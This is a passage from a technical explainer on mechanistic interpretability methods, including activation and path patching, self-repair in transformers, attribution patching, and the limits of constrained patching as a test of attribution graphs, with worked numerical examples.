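where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ is some measure of its output, such as the loss on "Jessica". Everything after $n$ recomputes. An ablation has the same form, but the replacement is meant to remove information. It can be zero, the component's average output (mean ablation), or its output on another, often unrelated, text (resample ablation).

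This quantity has two names, which causes confusion. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls it a total effect, while *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) calls it an indirect effect. Both names are correct, because the first paper treats the component as the source, while the second treats it as a mediator between the prompt and the output.

### Path patching

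Activation patching can show that a head matters, but not which later component uses its output. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to identify that component in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the one about Michael and Jessica. They measured how a sender head affects the query, key or value input of a receiver head, or the logits directly. Using path patching and mean ablation, they found a circuit of 26 heads. *The Same But Different* (2024) describes path patching as the most widely accepted technique in mechanistic interpretability.

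A path-patching experiment on one edge goes like this:

1. Run the model on the clean and counterfactual prompts and save every activation.
2. Run the clean prompt again with the sender at its counterfactual value. Clamp every other component between the sender and the receiver to its clean value.
3. Record the receiver's value. It can have changed only through the direct connection from the sender.
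4. Restore the sender, set the receiver to the recorded value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the output.

If the receiver is the output itself, the experiment ends at step 3 and gives the sender's direct effect on the output.

Kramár and colleagues write the whole procedure as a formula. Let $n_1$ be the sender, $n_2$ the receiver and $\mathbf{n}_{12}$ the components between them. Then

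$$\tilde{n}_2 = n_2\big(x \mid do(n_1 \leftarrow n_1(x')),\; do(\mathbf{n}_{12} \leftarrow \mathbf{n}_{12}(x))\big)$$

$$I(n_1 \to n_2) = \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x \mid do(n_2 \leftarrow \tilde{n}_2))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(\mathcal{M}(x)\big)$$

The clamping stops at the receiver, so later attention patterns, MLP layers and normalization denominators all respond to the new value of $n_2$. The edge effect therefore combines a direct effect, from sender to receiver, with a total effect, from receiver to output.

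In the earlier network with features $a$, $b$ and the backup $r$, patching the edge from $a$ to $b$ with the counterfactual value $a = 0$ lowers $b$ to 0 and leaves $r$ free to respond. The edge effect is therefore −2, the same as the natural indirect effect found earlier. It is the sum of the two path-specific effects that start with this edge, −8 and +6. An attribution graph gives the same edge a weight of 6, because the weight measures only what $a$ contributes to $b$'s preactivation. The two numbers measure different things, so they aren't directly comparable.

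### Testing a set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from single edges to any set of paths from input to output. Their example is a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x$$

The input appears four times, once for each path through the network. Giving every occurrence its own copy produces

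$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

To test whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$, a researcher puts the counterfactual prompt into $x_3$ and the clean prompt into the other three inputs. In an ordinary run, $f_0$ has only one output, which goes both to $f_1$ and to the final sum. Separate copies of the input let the researcher change only the output that goes to $f_1$. The effect measured this way is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect.

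Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also test a hypothesis in reverse, by changing all the paths that are unimportant under the hypothesis and checking that the output stays the same. They divide the average change in output by the average change from switching the whole input to get the share of the effect that the hypothesis fails to explain.

They tried this on induction, the tendency to continue a repeated pattern. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", a model should predict "athan". In the standard explanation, one head marks "athan" as the token that followed "N", and a later induction head finds the mark and copies "athan". This explanation is right about which heads matter, but even in a very small model, with two layers and only attention heads, its paths accounted for just 28.2% of what the induction heads did. Adding paths for each position's own token through other first-layer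 heads raised the figure to 48.6%, and letting the heads match several recent tokens raised it to 55.2%. The researchers then noticed that one induction head also promoted tokens because they had appeared before. Allowing for that brought the total to 73.5%.

Even a perfect score would not have shown that the hypothesis was complete, because the test measures only whether the chosen paths are sufficient on the chosen data. It can miss backup paths. Suppose an output is set by a majority vote of seven identical heads. A hypothesis that names any four of them passes, because those four are a majority even when the other three receive the counterfactual prompt.

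The counterfactual prompt also affects which components appear to matter. For prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the input of one head reduced this to 82.5%. When the researchers instead gave the head its input from a prompt with a different number, the rate was almost unchanged, at 88.0%. They suspect that the head detects whether a number comes before the hyphen, whatever the number is. A study of how the model uses the particular number should therefore leave this head out.

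### The Hydra effect

In Wang and colleagues' circuit, heads called name movers copy the right name to the output. The researchers also found, unexpectedly, that after they ablated these heads, other heads later in the model, known as backup name movers, did the copying instead.

McGrath and colleagues investigated this with whole layers. They used a language model from the Chinchilla family with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, and 1,209 factual prompts from the Counterfact dataset, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played professionally. For each layer they measured two effects on the logit of the model's most likely next token, $i$:

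$$DE_l = \Big[\frac{a_l}{\sigma}\,G\,W_U\Big]_i, \qquad TE_l = \big[\pi(x \mid do(a_l = \tilde{a}_l)) - \pi(x)\big]_i$$

$DE_l$ converts the layer's output $a_l$ on the original prompt directly into logits, skipping every later layer. Here $\sigma$ is the final normalization denominator, fixed at its original value, $G$ is a learned scaling, and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into logits. $TE_l$ is the change in the logit $\pi$ after a resample ablation, with all later computations free to change. The replacement values $\tilde{a}_l$ came from 15 other prompts in the dataset.

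For most layers and prompts, the drop in the logit after ablating a layer was smaller than $DE_l$. One would expect the drop to be at least that large, because ablating a useful layer removes its direct contribution and also damages the input to later layers.

To find out why, the researchers recalculated every later layer's direct effect after the ablation. All changes in a logit must eventually arrive through the direct effect of something, so with $\sigma$ fixed

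$$TE_l \approx -DE_l + \sum_{k} \Delta DE_k$$

where $k$ runs over the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated one. The sum is the compensation. If a layer contributes 2 logits and later layers make up 1.4 of them, the total effect is only −0.6.

In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLP layers normally suppress the model's top token, a behavior called erasure, but they did this less when the attention layer promoting that token was ablated.

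At middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Direct effect and compensation were most closely related at layer 23, where a straight line explained 92% of the variance. By that depth, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers erasing less, so the image of new heads growing fits less well there than at earlier layers.

Early layers showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no direct effect, but ablating them had a large total effect because later layers used their output.

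Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network, might explain the backup heads because it would favor redundancy. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout and still compensated for ablations, so dropout isn't necessary for compensation. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training may sometimes break components even without dropout, with a similar effect, but they did not test this.

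### Self-repair on ordinary text

Factual prompts are a narrow sample, and removing a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated single attention heads on ordinary pretraining text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

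$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta \text{logit} - \Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

If a head directly contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was greatest, so the phenomenon isn't limited to one task or to large ablations. The repair was incomplete and very noisy. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. A fixed rule such as "later layers restore 70%" therefore doesn't hold for individual tokens.

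Some of the repair needs no later head or MLP layer at all. Removing a head's output usually makes the residual stream a little smaller. The model then divides by a smaller normalization denominator, which enlarges everything that remains. If $S$ and $S'$ are the denominators before and after the ablation, and no later head or MLP layer responds, then

$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE_{\text{head}}$$

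Suppose the correct logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21 instead of −0.5. The 2% change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's contribution because it rescales the whole logit.

For one head in Pythia-160M, the normalization denominator shrank on about 91% of the selected tokens after resample ablation and on all of them after zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization accounts for around 30%, which they describe both as a share of the head's direct effect and as a share of the self-repair. They calculated this by dividing the repair from normalization by the head's direct effect, limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100%. They treat the estimate as a rough indication, which seems right given the noise.

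Researchers therefore have to choose separately whether to freeze or recompute the denominator. If they clamp every later head and MLP layer but recompute the final denominator, they can still measure some self-repair. An attribution graph freezes the denominators, so its edges leave this effect out.

Erasure accounts for more of the repair. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda traced much of the repair in the final MLP layer to a few neurons of this kind. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron alone compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differ from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

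Rushing and Nanda also found that, on broader text, the backup name movers sometimes copy names without any ablation, so their role isn't limited to replacing ablated heads. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that once one has done it, its output keeps later heads from repeating it. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, the backups began copying names. This explanation can't cover every case, since induction heads don't seem to be repaired in the same way.

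Some self-repair may be an artifact of the experiment. Zero ablation in particular can put the model in a state that no real text would produce, so its behavior may be a poor guide to how it normally works. Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing the normalization denominators or avoiding zero ablation, and they mention path patching as an alternative to patching full components.

### When direct and total effects disagree

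A large direct effect with a small total effect suggests that something later in the model compensated for the change. Clamping the candidates one at a time can show which was responsible. If freezing the normalization denominators brings the measured effect back up to the direct effect, normalization was the cause. If restoring it requires clamping a later attention layer, a backup head is more likely.

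A small direct effect with a large total effect suggests that other components mediate the effect, as in the early layers of the Chinchilla model. But when attention heads are counted as mediators, no component at an earlier token position has a direct effect on the output, so a direct effect of zero there is not evidence about the particular component.

Agreement between the two is harder to interpret. In the network with $a$, $b$ and $r$, suppose we raise the backup's weight on $y$ from 2 to 8/3. When $a$ is set to 0, $r$ replaces all 8 units lost through $b$, so the total effect is −2, the same as the direct effect. Someone comparing only those two numbers would conclude that $a$ has no indirect influence, when it has two large indirect routes that cancel.

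Researchers disagree more about what these measurements mean for a component's importance than about the measurements themselves. A head with a large direct effect and perfect backup contributes substantially to the intact model's output, yet removing it leaves the output unchanged. McGrath and colleagues worry that automated methods that rank components by total effect will misrepresent how the intact model works. Rushing and Nanda are less concerned, arguing that a few components matter far more than the rest, so partial repair seldom changes which ones belong in a circuit, although it can exclude borderline cases. Their argument is reassuring for finding circuits, but much less so for estimating how strong each component's effect is.

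Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, warn against adding up the direct effects of several heads to predict what will happen when all of them are ablated, because final normalization and later interactions can both be nonlinear. They studied how Pythia-410M's preference between two answer words changes with the number of Bs and Cs in the prompt. They used each head's direct contribution only to shortlist 192 of the model's 384 heads. They then narrowed the list by intervening on single heads, and chose the final sets by intervening on several at once.

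Ablating a single head removed about 91% of the count's effect on the answer when all the Bs came first, but ablating 12 heads removed only 65.5% when all the Cs came first. Li and colleagues prove a bound on the error from adding up direct contributions, but the bound assumes that the interactions are small, and the intervention is needed to test that assumption.

### From heads to features

A model has far more features than heads, which makes it expensive to test them one by one. The problem already exists for neurons. Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as each component changes:

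$$\hat{I}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}$$

Attribution patching needs two ordinary runs and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching applies the same approximation to an edge. It multiplies the change the sender makes to the residual stream by the gradient of the output measure with respect to the receiver's input.

The method is fast, but it can miss compensation that begins only after a large change. For the edge from $a$ to $b$ in the small network, it gives −12, the same as multiplying the graph's weights, but the measured effect is −2.

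Attribution patching also does badly when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, because a small error in either one can then make the estimate far too small. Kramár and colleagues examined three neurons whose effects it had badly underestimated. Two had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects, and the third had no direct effect. To fix this, they repeat the estimate once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer set to zero, and average the sizes of the results. Zeroing a layer's gradient is equivalent to clamping its output to the clean value, so this method uses clamped estimates to find components whose effects are hidden in a free run.

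Marks and colleagues applied these ideas to sparse autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. For verb agreement, one of their tasks, they used pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers" and measured how strongly the model prefers "are" to "is". They treated each feature and each reconstruction error as a node, and scored it by the estimated effect of switching it from its value on one prompt to its value on the other. Where there was no second prompt, they estimated the effect of setting the node to zero. The simple gradient underestimated effects in the earliest layers, so they averaged gradients at ten points between the old and new values.

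To check the resulting circuits, they set every node outside a circuit to its average value and measured how much of the model's performance remained. Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of it, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to reach half. The count includes error nodes but excludes the first two layers, because features there respond to specific words that may not recur in the test data.

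They also used features to repair a classifier meant to predict a person's profession but trained on data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. They removed the features that a person judged irrelevant to profession and let the rest of the model run. The lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24.4% to 76.0%.

For an edge from an upstream node $u$ to a neighboring downstream node $d$, their score is

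$$\widehat{IE}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \;\nabla_u d \;(u' - u)$$

where $m$ is the output score and $u'$ is the value of $u$ on the other prompt. The factors are how much $u$ changes, how strongly $d$ responds, and how strongly the output responds to $d$. When an edge connects the residual stream at one layer to the residual stream at the next, they subtract the routes through the attention and MLP components in between, since other edges already count those.

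An attribution graph's edge has no counterpart to $\nabla_d m$. It measures only the effect on the target feature, and the influence score separately accounts for the target feature's effect on the output. A connection can therefore be strong in an attribution graph but weak in a sparse feature circuit because the target feature has little effect on the output. A proper test of an attribution graph's edge measures the target feature itself, with the routes through other features blocked.

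## How constrained patching works and what it cannot fail to confirm

Constrained patching blocks the routes through other features by clamping whole MLP layers. Ameisen and colleagues designed it for cross-layer transcoders and use it as the main test of their graphs. If a graph has a direct edge between two features and the clamped layers reach the second one, the experiment is guaranteed to reproduce that edge, even if the underlying model computes nothing resembling either feature.

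### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to multiply a feature $s$, with activation $a_s$ on the prompt, by some factor $M$. She proceeds like this:

1. Run the underlying model on the prompt. Record every MLP output $y^{\ell}$, the attention patterns and the feature activations.
2. Choose a patching range, from layer $p$ to layer $q$.
3. For each layer in the range, take the recorded MLP output and change only the feature's contribution to it:

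$$\tilde{y}^{\ell} = y^{\ell} + (M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell}, \qquad p \le \ell \le q$$

4. Run the model again with the MLP outputs in the range clamped to these values. The attention heads use their recorded patterns, but they still carry the altered information between token positions.
5. After layer $q$, let each MLP layer compute its output from whatever the residual stream now contains. Keep the attention patterns at their recorded values to the end, because the graph doesn't cover changes in them.
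6. Compare the features and logits with those from the first run.

Here $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the vector the feature contributes at layer $\ell$, as before. Setting $M$ to 0 removes the feature. Setting it to −1, as Ameisen and colleagues do in their acronym study, reverses the sign of the feature's original value, so the edit subtracts twice what the feature contributed.

The researcher calculates all the values in step 3 before the second run starts. Layer 5's clamped output therefore doesn't depend on what the edit did at layer 4, and the edit is the only change to any MLP output in the range.

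For a supernode, the researcher adds up the changes for all its members. The members may sit in and contribute to different layers, so the layer range has to be wide enough for the whole group. They also tend to excite one another, which Ameisen and colleagues look for when they form a group. Clamping keeps this mutual excitation from adding to the edit.

### Counting the same effect twice

A feature in a per-layer transcoder contributes to only one layer, so a researcher can change it there. An edge in a cross-layer graph adds up contributions at several layers, so an edit at one layer would test only part of it. But adding the change at every layer as the model runs can count the feature's effect more than once, so Ameisen and colleagues avoid doing this.

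Their example is a feature in layer 1 that contributes to the MLP outputs of layers 2, 3 and onward. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it contributes 4 units to layer 2's output and 2 units to layer 3's, in the same direction. In the transcoder's approximation, removing the feature should subtract 6 units from the residual stream by the end of layer 3.

The underlying model could have produced the 2 units at layer 3 in more than one way. Layer 3 might read layer 2's output and add half that amount. Or it might compute the 2 units from something earlier in the residual stream, which the edit doesn't touch. The transcoder could have the same decoder vectors in both cases, because it is trained to match each layer's output, not the order of computation.

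| How the researcher removes the feature | Change if layer 3 reads layer 2 | Change if layer 3 reads something earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Edit layer 2 and let layer 3 recompute | −6 | −4 |
| Subtract at each layer as the model runs | −8 | −6 |
| Clamp layers 2 and 3 to precomputed values | −6 | −6 |

The −8 comes from double counting. Layer 3 adds half of layer 2's output, so once that output drops to 0, layer 3's output is already 0 when the researcher subtracts another 2. The problem gets worse with depth. If layer 4 adds half of layer 3's output, the feature should account for 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 units. Subtracting at every layer leaves layers 2, 3 and 4 with outputs of 0, −2 and −2, so the stream loses 11.

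Precomputing the outputs gives −6 however the model works, which is what a researcher wants when she doesn't know how it works. The first row of the table is also constrained patching, but its range covers only layer 2, and the result there depends on how the model works. Clamping prevents double counting inside the range, but the feature's contributions beyond the range still depend on the model's later computation.

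### What reaches a feature depends on its layer

Inside the range, a feature responds to the edit but can't pass the response on through its MLP layer. Suppose the source is in layer 1 and the range covers layers 1 to 5. A feature in layer 3 reads a residual stream that contains the edit, so its activation changes. But the outputs of layers 3, 4 and 5 have already been fixed, so the new activation can't affect them.

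Ameisen and colleagues say that this overwrites the layer 3 feature's knock-on effects at least partly, and perhaps completely. Part of the effect could survive because a cross-layer feature in layer 3 also represents contributions to layers 6 and later. Those layers run freely, and the edit is still in the residual stream when they read from it, so their outputs may change much as one would predict from the feature's decoder vectors for those layers.

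After the range, MLP layers respond to the edit and to one another, so a feature there can receive both the source's direct effect and indirect effects through other layers. The exception is layer 6, the first layer after the range. Its features receive only the direct effect, as features inside the range do, because they read the stream before layer 6 has added anything, and every MLP output already in the stream is clamped.

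The logits come after every possible range, so they receive what the source contributed directly within the range, plus the responses of any MLP layers left free. If the range runs to the last layer, no MLP layers are left free and the logits receive only the direct contribution.

This makes the end of the range decisive for testing a chain. Take a graph in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit of token X. Put A in layer 1, B in layer 4 and C in layer 8, and start the range at layer 1:

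| Range ends at | What changes B | What changes C |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | A's direct contribution | A's contributions to layers 1–3 and the responses of MLP layers 4–7 |
| Layer 5 | A's direct contribution | A's contributions to layers 1–5 and the responses of MLP layers 6–7 |
| Layer 8 | A's direct contribution | A's direct contribution |

B falls by the same amount in every row. Only the first row lets B's own layer respond, so only that row can show whether B's drop affects C. A researcher who used the last row would see B fall, and might see C fall a little too, without having tested the link between them.

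### Why a direct edge always passes

The weight $A_{s \to t}$ of an edge from $s$ to a target $t$ adds up every route from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder. Now suppose the range starts at the source's layer and ends at the target's. The edit adds $(M-1)\,a_s\,d_s^{\,\ell}$ at each layer on the way, and no MLP layer responds. The same routes carry the edit to the same encoder. With the normalization denominators held fixed as well, the target's preactivation $h_t$ changes by

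$$\Delta h_t = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (M-1)\,a_s\,(d_s^{\,\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell \to t}\,e_t = (M-1)\,A_{s \to t}$$

The right-hand side is the edge weight times a number the researcher chose. For the earlier edge of weight 3 into a target with preactivation 2.5, removing the source must bring the target to −0.5, and reversing the source's sign must bring it to −3.5. The researcher could have calculated both results from the graph without running the intervention.

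The formula includes no property of the model's MLP layers, because the researcher has clamped them all. It would hold even for a very bad dictionary. If someone filled a transcoder with random encoder and decoder vectors, its features would mean nothing, but the graph would still have edges between whichever features were active, and constrained patching would confirm every edge.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that steering experiments with frozen attention patterns are nearly forced to confirm the direct interactions in a graph, and that the confirmation is guaranteed when the range ends at the layer of the target's encoder. If the range ends well before the target, the result can differ from the edge weight, because some MLP layers in between can respond and the edit leaves out whatever the source contributes to those layers.

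They conclude that only the knock-on effects test the graph. In the chain from A to X, inhibiting A gives them an inhibitory effect on B "for free", so the experiment tests whether C and the output then respond as the graph predicts.

Feature B is part of a transcoder trained to approximate one of the underlying model's MLP layers, and the model itself contains no such feature. When a researcher reports that B fell, she means that the transcoder's encoder computed a smaller activation for B from the altered residual stream. To find out whether the MLP layer itself now adds less of B's decoder vector to the stream, she has to let that layer run. The layer may respond differently from B, or a feature that was inactive on the prompt may turn on and make up the difference. Either effect would show up in C or in the logits and count against the graph.

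The guarantee also affects how to interpret tests on many features. To compare influence scores with measured effects, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in a set of graphs, using a patching range from the feature's own layer $i$ to layer $i + 2$, a choice they describe as arbitrary. For targets up to layer $i + 3$, such an ablation measures a direct effect that the edge weight already fixes, apart from normalization and thresholds. The influence score differs from this effect because it rescales the edges and counts longer paths, but some agreement is still built in for these nearby targets, so targets in later layers are a fairer test.

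### What a confirmed edge still checks

A confirmed edge is good evidence that the code works. Hanna and Ameisen compute edge weights with a backward pass, placing the target's encoder vector where the target reads the stream and propagating it back as a gradient. An intervention uses a forward pass. The two calculations share little code beyond the model, so a discrepancy points to a mistake in one of them, such as an edit at the wrong token position or an attention pattern that someone forgot to freeze. This check is worth running before any experiment whose outcome is in doubt.

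It can also check normalization. The caveat in Ameisen and colleagues' appendix mentions frozen attention patterns but not frozen normalization denominators, and the equality above needs both to be frozen. If the denominators are recomputed, removing a feature usually slightly enlarges everything left in the residual stream, as in the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda studied.

This hardly matters for a strong edge. If the division enlarges the stream by 2%, the target that should land at −0.5 lands at −0.51. But it can reverse the apparent sign of a weak edge into a strongly active target. Suppose the target's preactivation is 15 and the edge contributes 0.2 to it. Removing the source should lower the target to 14.8, but 14.8 × 1.02 is about 15.1, so the target rises even though the graph is correct about the direct contribution.

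Using a model without normalization would remove the discrepancy. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* describes how fine-tuning can remove every normalization layer from the GPT-2 models, raising cross-entropy loss by only 0.03 for the largest. In these models, converting a component's output directly into logits gives its exact direct effect. The edge weight and the measurement then agree to within rounding, which makes the check on the code stricter but doesn't make the confirmation of an edge more informative.

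The guarantee covers only preactivations. If the target's preactivation falls below its threshold, a plot of activations can show less than the full direct effect, even though the experiment reproduced that effect exactly in the preactivation.

### Where to end the range

For a cross-layer feature, ending the range at a later layer brings more of the feature's own contributions into the edit, which tends to strengthen the measured effect. It also clamps more of the layers that would have responded, which removes knock-on effects.

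Ameisen and colleagues use this in their acronym example. The features for "Analytics" raise the "DAG" logit mostly through features for saying an A in the right place, for saying "DA" and for saying "DAG", all of which are in layer 13 or later. The researchers start the range at layer 1, inhibit one Analytics feature at a time, and vary the last layer. They expect the effect on the logit to level off before layer 13 and then shrink as the range extends toward the final layer, because a range that includes the intermediate features stops them from passing the effect on. This sweep shows roughly where the mediating features are. It can also contradict the graph, because if the effect stayed as large when the range covered all those features, they couldn't be carrying much of it.

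No patching range captures everything a cross-layer feature does. If the range ends early, the edit leaves out the feature's contributions to later layers, and these shrink only if the underlying model computes them from something the edit changed. If the range ends late, the mediators can't respond to the edit. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a feature's entire effect hard to measure. It may be one reason they often have to push features well past zero before the output changes.

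For each supernode in the acronym study, they end the range at whichever layer suppresses the logit most. This is a reasonable way to find an effect, but it makes the effect's size hard to interpret, because they report the largest of several values and did not use the graph to choose the layer in advance. They give this as one reason their validation is coarse. In one demonstration of their library, Hanna and colleagues instead end the range late enough for all the edited features to have an effect. Researchers following these two rules could report different numbers for the same intervention.

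A single range is therefore weaker evidence about a chain than a short range and a long one together. With the denominators frozen, the long range must give the direct effect, and any further change under the short range must involve layers that were free to respond. For cross-layer features, this comparison is slightly confounded because the short range also edits fewer of the source's contributions.

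### The worked example, layer by layer

The invented network from earlier has none of these complications, so it shows what is left of the problem when every feature contributes at only one layer. Put $a$ in layer 1, $b$ in layer 2 and the backup $r$ in layer 3. As before, $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(3a - 2)$, $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(3 - b)$ and $y = a + 2b + 2r$. On the prompt, $a = 2$, $b = 4$, $r = 0$ and $y = 10$. The researcher sets $a$ to 0 and tries every range that starts at layer 1:

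| Range | $b$ as measured | $b$ as later layers receive it | $r$ | $y$ | Change in $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | −4 |
| Layers 1–2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −2 |
| Layers 1–3 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | −2 |

In every row, $b$'s preactivation drops from 4 to −2. This drop of 6 equals the weight of the edge from $a$ to $b$. All three experiments confirm the edge, but they could not have failed to do so.

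The second and third columns differ in the last two rows because a clamped layer keeps sending out its old value. In this run, $b$ still supplies 8 of $y$'s original 10. Someone who looked only at the measured features would see $b$ switched off and $y$ down by 2, and might wrongly conclude that $b$ hardly affects $y$.

Extending the range from layer 2 to layer 3 changes nothing, because with $b$'s output held at 4, $r$ stays off whether or not we clamp it.

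No range gives the −10 that came from clamping $r$ and leaving $b$ free, because any range that starts at layer 1 and reaches $r$ in layer 3 also covers $b$ in layer 2. In this tiny network, she could solve this by dropping the requirement that the range be continuous, because $r$ is the only feature in its layer. But in a language model, layer 3 would hold thousands of other features, and clamping the layer would freeze them too.

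Subtracting one range from another doesn't help either. The difference between the first two rows is −2, which combines the loss of 8 through $b$ with the gain of 6 from the backup. A researcher who took it for the strength of the path from $a$ through $b$ to $y$ would underestimate that strength by a factor of four.

She could try to get the −10 by adding the results of separate runs. Setting $a$ to 0 with layers 1 to 3 clamped gives the direct effect of $a$ on $y$, which is −2. Setting $b$ to 0 with layers 2 and 3 clamped gives the direct effect of $b$, which is −8. The sum is −10, but both numbers are edge weights that these runs were certain to produce. Adding them is a calculation from the graph and doesn't test whether the model would behave that way.

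Clamping by layer separates effects by where they occur in the network, but several paths can pass through the same layers. Isolating one path requires control over single features, or over what each later component receives, as in path patching. Constrained patching is simpler and takes less compute, and it can show that some layer between A and X matters. Showing that B is the reason requires more, such as a second intervention on B itself.

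### Clamping every later layer

If the range runs from the source's layer to the last layer, constrained patching becomes direct-effects patching, one of the three modes in Hanna and colleagues' library.

In the library, a user specifies an intervention by layer, token position, feature number and new value, and gets back the new logits and feature activations. As with the table above, the returned activations need careful reading, because a feature in a clamped layer can have a new activation that was not passed on to any later computation. The paper names the three modes but does not specify which denominators each one freezes. Anyone reporting a result should therefore state which denominators were frozen, which layers were clamped and how attention was treated.

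With attention patterns and denominators frozen, direct-effects patching changes the logit of X by $(M-1)$ times the weight of the source's edge to X. Ameisen and colleagues avoid clamping every MLP output in this way when they validate graphs, on the grounds that it would leave no hypothesis about the model's response to test.

Constrained patching is still useful as a baseline for a run in which later layers respond. A researcher could read the direct effect off the graph, but measuring it with the same code used for the other run keeps errors in that code from distorting the comparison.

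A null result in this mode doesn't mean a feature is unimportant. The Dallas features in the earlier example could be essential to the answer "Austin" and still show almost no effect here if they act mainly through the Texas features.

The guarantee also does not extend from logits to probabilities. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit of X by 2 and every other logit by 3, and these changes match the graph's edges exactly. X still becomes more likely, because its logit fell by less than the others.

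## Case studies that clamped a range of layers

Ameisen and colleagues used constrained patching on an acronym, a sports question and a sum, and Hanna and colleagues later used it on the Dallas prompt in an open model. In all four cases, the output changed roughly as the graphs suggested. How much of each graph these results support depends on which layers could still respond to the intervention.

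### Suppressing the words of an acronym

In the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each excite features for their first letter. The features are grouped under names like "say D_", "say _A" and "say DA_", where the underscore leaves a letter open. These groups feed a "say DAG" group and the logit.

Ameisen and colleagues suppressed one supernode at a time by setting each of its features to −1 times its original value, and measured how much of its original activation every other supernode kept. Suppressing a word's supernode weakened the features for the word's first letter. Suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" also weakened the "say DA_" supernode, which combines their initials.

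The drop in the letter features was almost guaranteed because each word has a direct edge to its letter. The drop in "say DA_" is more informative. If "Digital" acts on it mainly through "say D_", the drop depends on the model's own MLP layers passing on a weaker D signal. But "Digital" may also contribute to "say DA_" directly, and separating the two effects would require a second run with a longer range of layers. The drop in the "DAG" logit is similarly ambiguous because each word also has a direct edge to the logit.

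Suppressing "say _A" or "say DA_" at −1 had only a minor effect on the logit. Ameisen and colleagues note that the "say _A" group contains one feature, while "say D_" contains six, and that "say _A" influences the logit indirectly, through "say DA_". Suppressing "say _A" had a visible effect when they increased the strength to −5.

At −5 the edit subtracts six times a feature's original contribution, compared with twice at −1, so even a perfectly linear model would have shown three times the effect. The weak result at −1 is therefore no evidence against the arrow, and the visible result at −5 is little evidence of how much the unmodified model relies on "say _A". The −5 edit also moves the model further from its state on the original prompt, which makes the graph less reliable.

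### Moving the end of the range

The end-layer sweep for the "Analytics" features tests the graph's prediction that these features' effect on the logit levels off before layer 13 and then shrinks. Ameisen and colleagues used a large steering factor and started the range at layer 1, the model's first layer with an MLP.

Moving the end one layer deeper, to layer $q$, enlarges the edit but stops layer $q$ from responding. If $E(q)$ is the drop in the logit, and effects simply add up, then

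$$E(q) - E(q-1) = g_q - m_q$$

where $g_q$ is the extra drop from editing the feature's contribution to layer $q$, and $m_q$ is the drop that layer $q$ was causing by responding. For an "Analytics" feature, $g_q$ should dominate in the early layers and then fade. From layer 13 onward $m_q$ should take over.

As a hypothetical example of how this locates the mediators, suppose a feature contributes one unit to each of layers 1 to 6 and nothing to later layers. Removing one unit lowers the logit by 0.1 directly, by 0.5 through a mediator in layer 13, and by 0.3 through a separate mediator in layer 15.

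| Range ends at | Units removed | Direct | Through layer 13 | Through layer 15 | Drop in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Layer 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Layer 12 | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
| Layer 13 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | 2.4 |
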